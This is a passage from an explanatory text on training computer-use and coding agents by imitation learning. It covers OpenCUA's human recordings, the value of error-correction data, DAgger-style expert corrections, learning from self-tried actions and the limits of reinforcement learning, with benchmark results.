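*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed open account of training on human computer use. People recorded 22,625 tasks on their own computers, with an average of 18.6 steps per task after the researchers merged thousands of small mouse and keyboard events into meaningful actions. The researchers paired each click with an image from before the mouse began to move. Otherwise the pointer would already have been on the right button, and the clone could have learned to click wherever the pointer was, just as a driving clone can learn to brake whenever the dashboard light shows that the driver is braking.

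Trained on these pairs alone, the clone completed only 4.4% of OSWorld, a standard test of 369 desktop tasks. The researchers then used another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write out reasoning for each step, including what had changed on the screen and whether the previous action had been a mistake. They had not required the people to work perfectly. When someone made a mistake, the researchers kept it in the history given to the clone but did not train the clone on the wrong action, so it could learn from the correction without learning to make the mistake.

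The largest model reached 45.0% on OSWorld with this method. Its training also included 8,000 runs by another AI system, so the score doesn't measure the effect of human demonstrations alone. People supplied the actions but not the reasoning. Doubling the limit from 50 to 100 steps raised the model's success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues explain that most tasks need fewer than 50 steps, and that agents waste extra steps in loops because they are poor at recognizing their mistakes. OSWorld scores have since risen, and Bang and colleagues measured 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026.

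Many developers keep only successful recordings, and how they define success affects whether the agent sees people repair errors. Suppose a person makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs half of those errors. If any unrepaired error makes a task fail, about 61% of 50-step tasks succeed, but only 36% contain no errors. Filtering for the right final result keeps all the successes, while filtering for flawless work discards two-fifths of them, including every one that shows a repair.

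*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, warns that keeping only successful recordings can remove the examples agents need to learn diagnosis and repair. Some newer projects keep such examples. *VeriGraph* (2026) retains a small share of recordings with mistakes, as long as they end in an acceptable answer. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) keeps even some failed attempts if they show useful diagnosis and correction, but rejects those that repeat ineffective actions.

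Bang and colleagues' results suggest that one-directional training can also weaken a skill the model had before. Ordinary text contains bug reports, forum threads and revised drafts in which people find and fix mistakes, so a language model may have learned something about recovery before it is trained on any demonstrations. The general-purpose models, including one with only 9 billion parameters, improved most when told to restore an earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, which is over three times that size but had been trained further on computer tasks, improved much less. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra training caused the weakness.

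Keeping human corrections may still not be enough, because people and agents make different mistakes. Bu and colleagues found that the mistakes in the human recordings were mostly slips that were obvious at once, such as a misplaced click. Agents more often misjudged the plan or how much of the task they had finished, and these mistakes became apparent only several steps later. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of 100,000 steps, with the human steps taken from the OpenCUA recordings.

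| Training data | Success after an error | Success on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Human steps without corrections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| 90% of the above, 10% human corrections | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| 90% human steps, 10% corrections of agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
| 90% agent steps, 10% corrections of agents' errors | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Human corrections added little, while the same number of corrections of agents' errors nearly doubled success after an error. In the robot experiments in *EgoRecovery*, human recoveries likewise helped little until the robot also had some of its own. But when Bu and colleagues raised the share of corrections to 30%, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, lower than with none. They think the model had learned to reconsider steps that were fine.

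### Learning from the agent's own states

DAgger addresses this mismatch by collecting expert corrections in the states the clone reaches. It is easier to use with software agents than in a cockpit, because the expert can be a stronger language model that reads the record of a run up to any point and gives the next action. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) applies a related idea to coding agents by having the student model begin a task and the expert take over partway through.

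In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested DAgger on 466 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They used a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher for two smaller student models. During training, the teacher and student took turns at random, with the student acting more often as training went on. For comparison, they also trained students by ordinary cloning, using only the teacher's runs that passed the software's tests.

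| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

If the tests are treated as independent, DAgger's lead over cloning is about one and a half standard errors for the smaller student and just over two for the larger. A second measurement supports the explanation. On states the smaller student reached by itself, the gap between its choices and the teacher's shrank early in ordinary cloning and then grew again, whereas it stayed small with DAgger. *ReTerm* (2026) collects about 10,000 recoveries in which a teacher takes over after the student has failed, and trains the student only on what the teacher does next.

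An agent can also learn from its mistakes without a teacher. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had language models try actions of their own at points in expert demonstrations and recorded the results. One method first trained the model to predict the result of each action, then to imitate the expert. Another had the model compare the results and explain why the expert's action was better. Both beat ordinary imitation in all eight test environments. On a simulated shopping site, predicting results raised the smallest model's success rate from 41.8% to 60.2%. On a travel-planning task, explanations raised the largest model's success rate from 17.2% to 32.2%.

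Trying the actions was important. When the largest model learned from explanations written without trying alternatives, its success rate on the shopping site was 25.0%, compared with 47.3% for ordinary imitation. As with the indirect clones of crane operators, part of the benefit seems to come from learning how the controlled system responds. But each trial ended after a single action, so the agent saw the immediate result of a mistake but not how to recover after several more steps.

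Reinforcement learning gives the agent longer practice. It can reward a run that ends well even if the agent made mistakes and repaired them, which imitation of flawless work can't do. But it only works if the agent sometimes succeeds. GRPO, the method Li and colleagues tested, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. If an agent succeeds 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group of eight will fail 85% of the time, leaving nothing to reinforce. This probably explains why reinforcement learning alone barely improved their small models.

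Zhang, Chen and colleagues applied the same method on three tasks to models that differed in their earlier training. Models that had first learned from their own alternative actions ended up performing better than those that had only imitated experts. Models with no earlier training on the tasks did worst, and their training was unstable.
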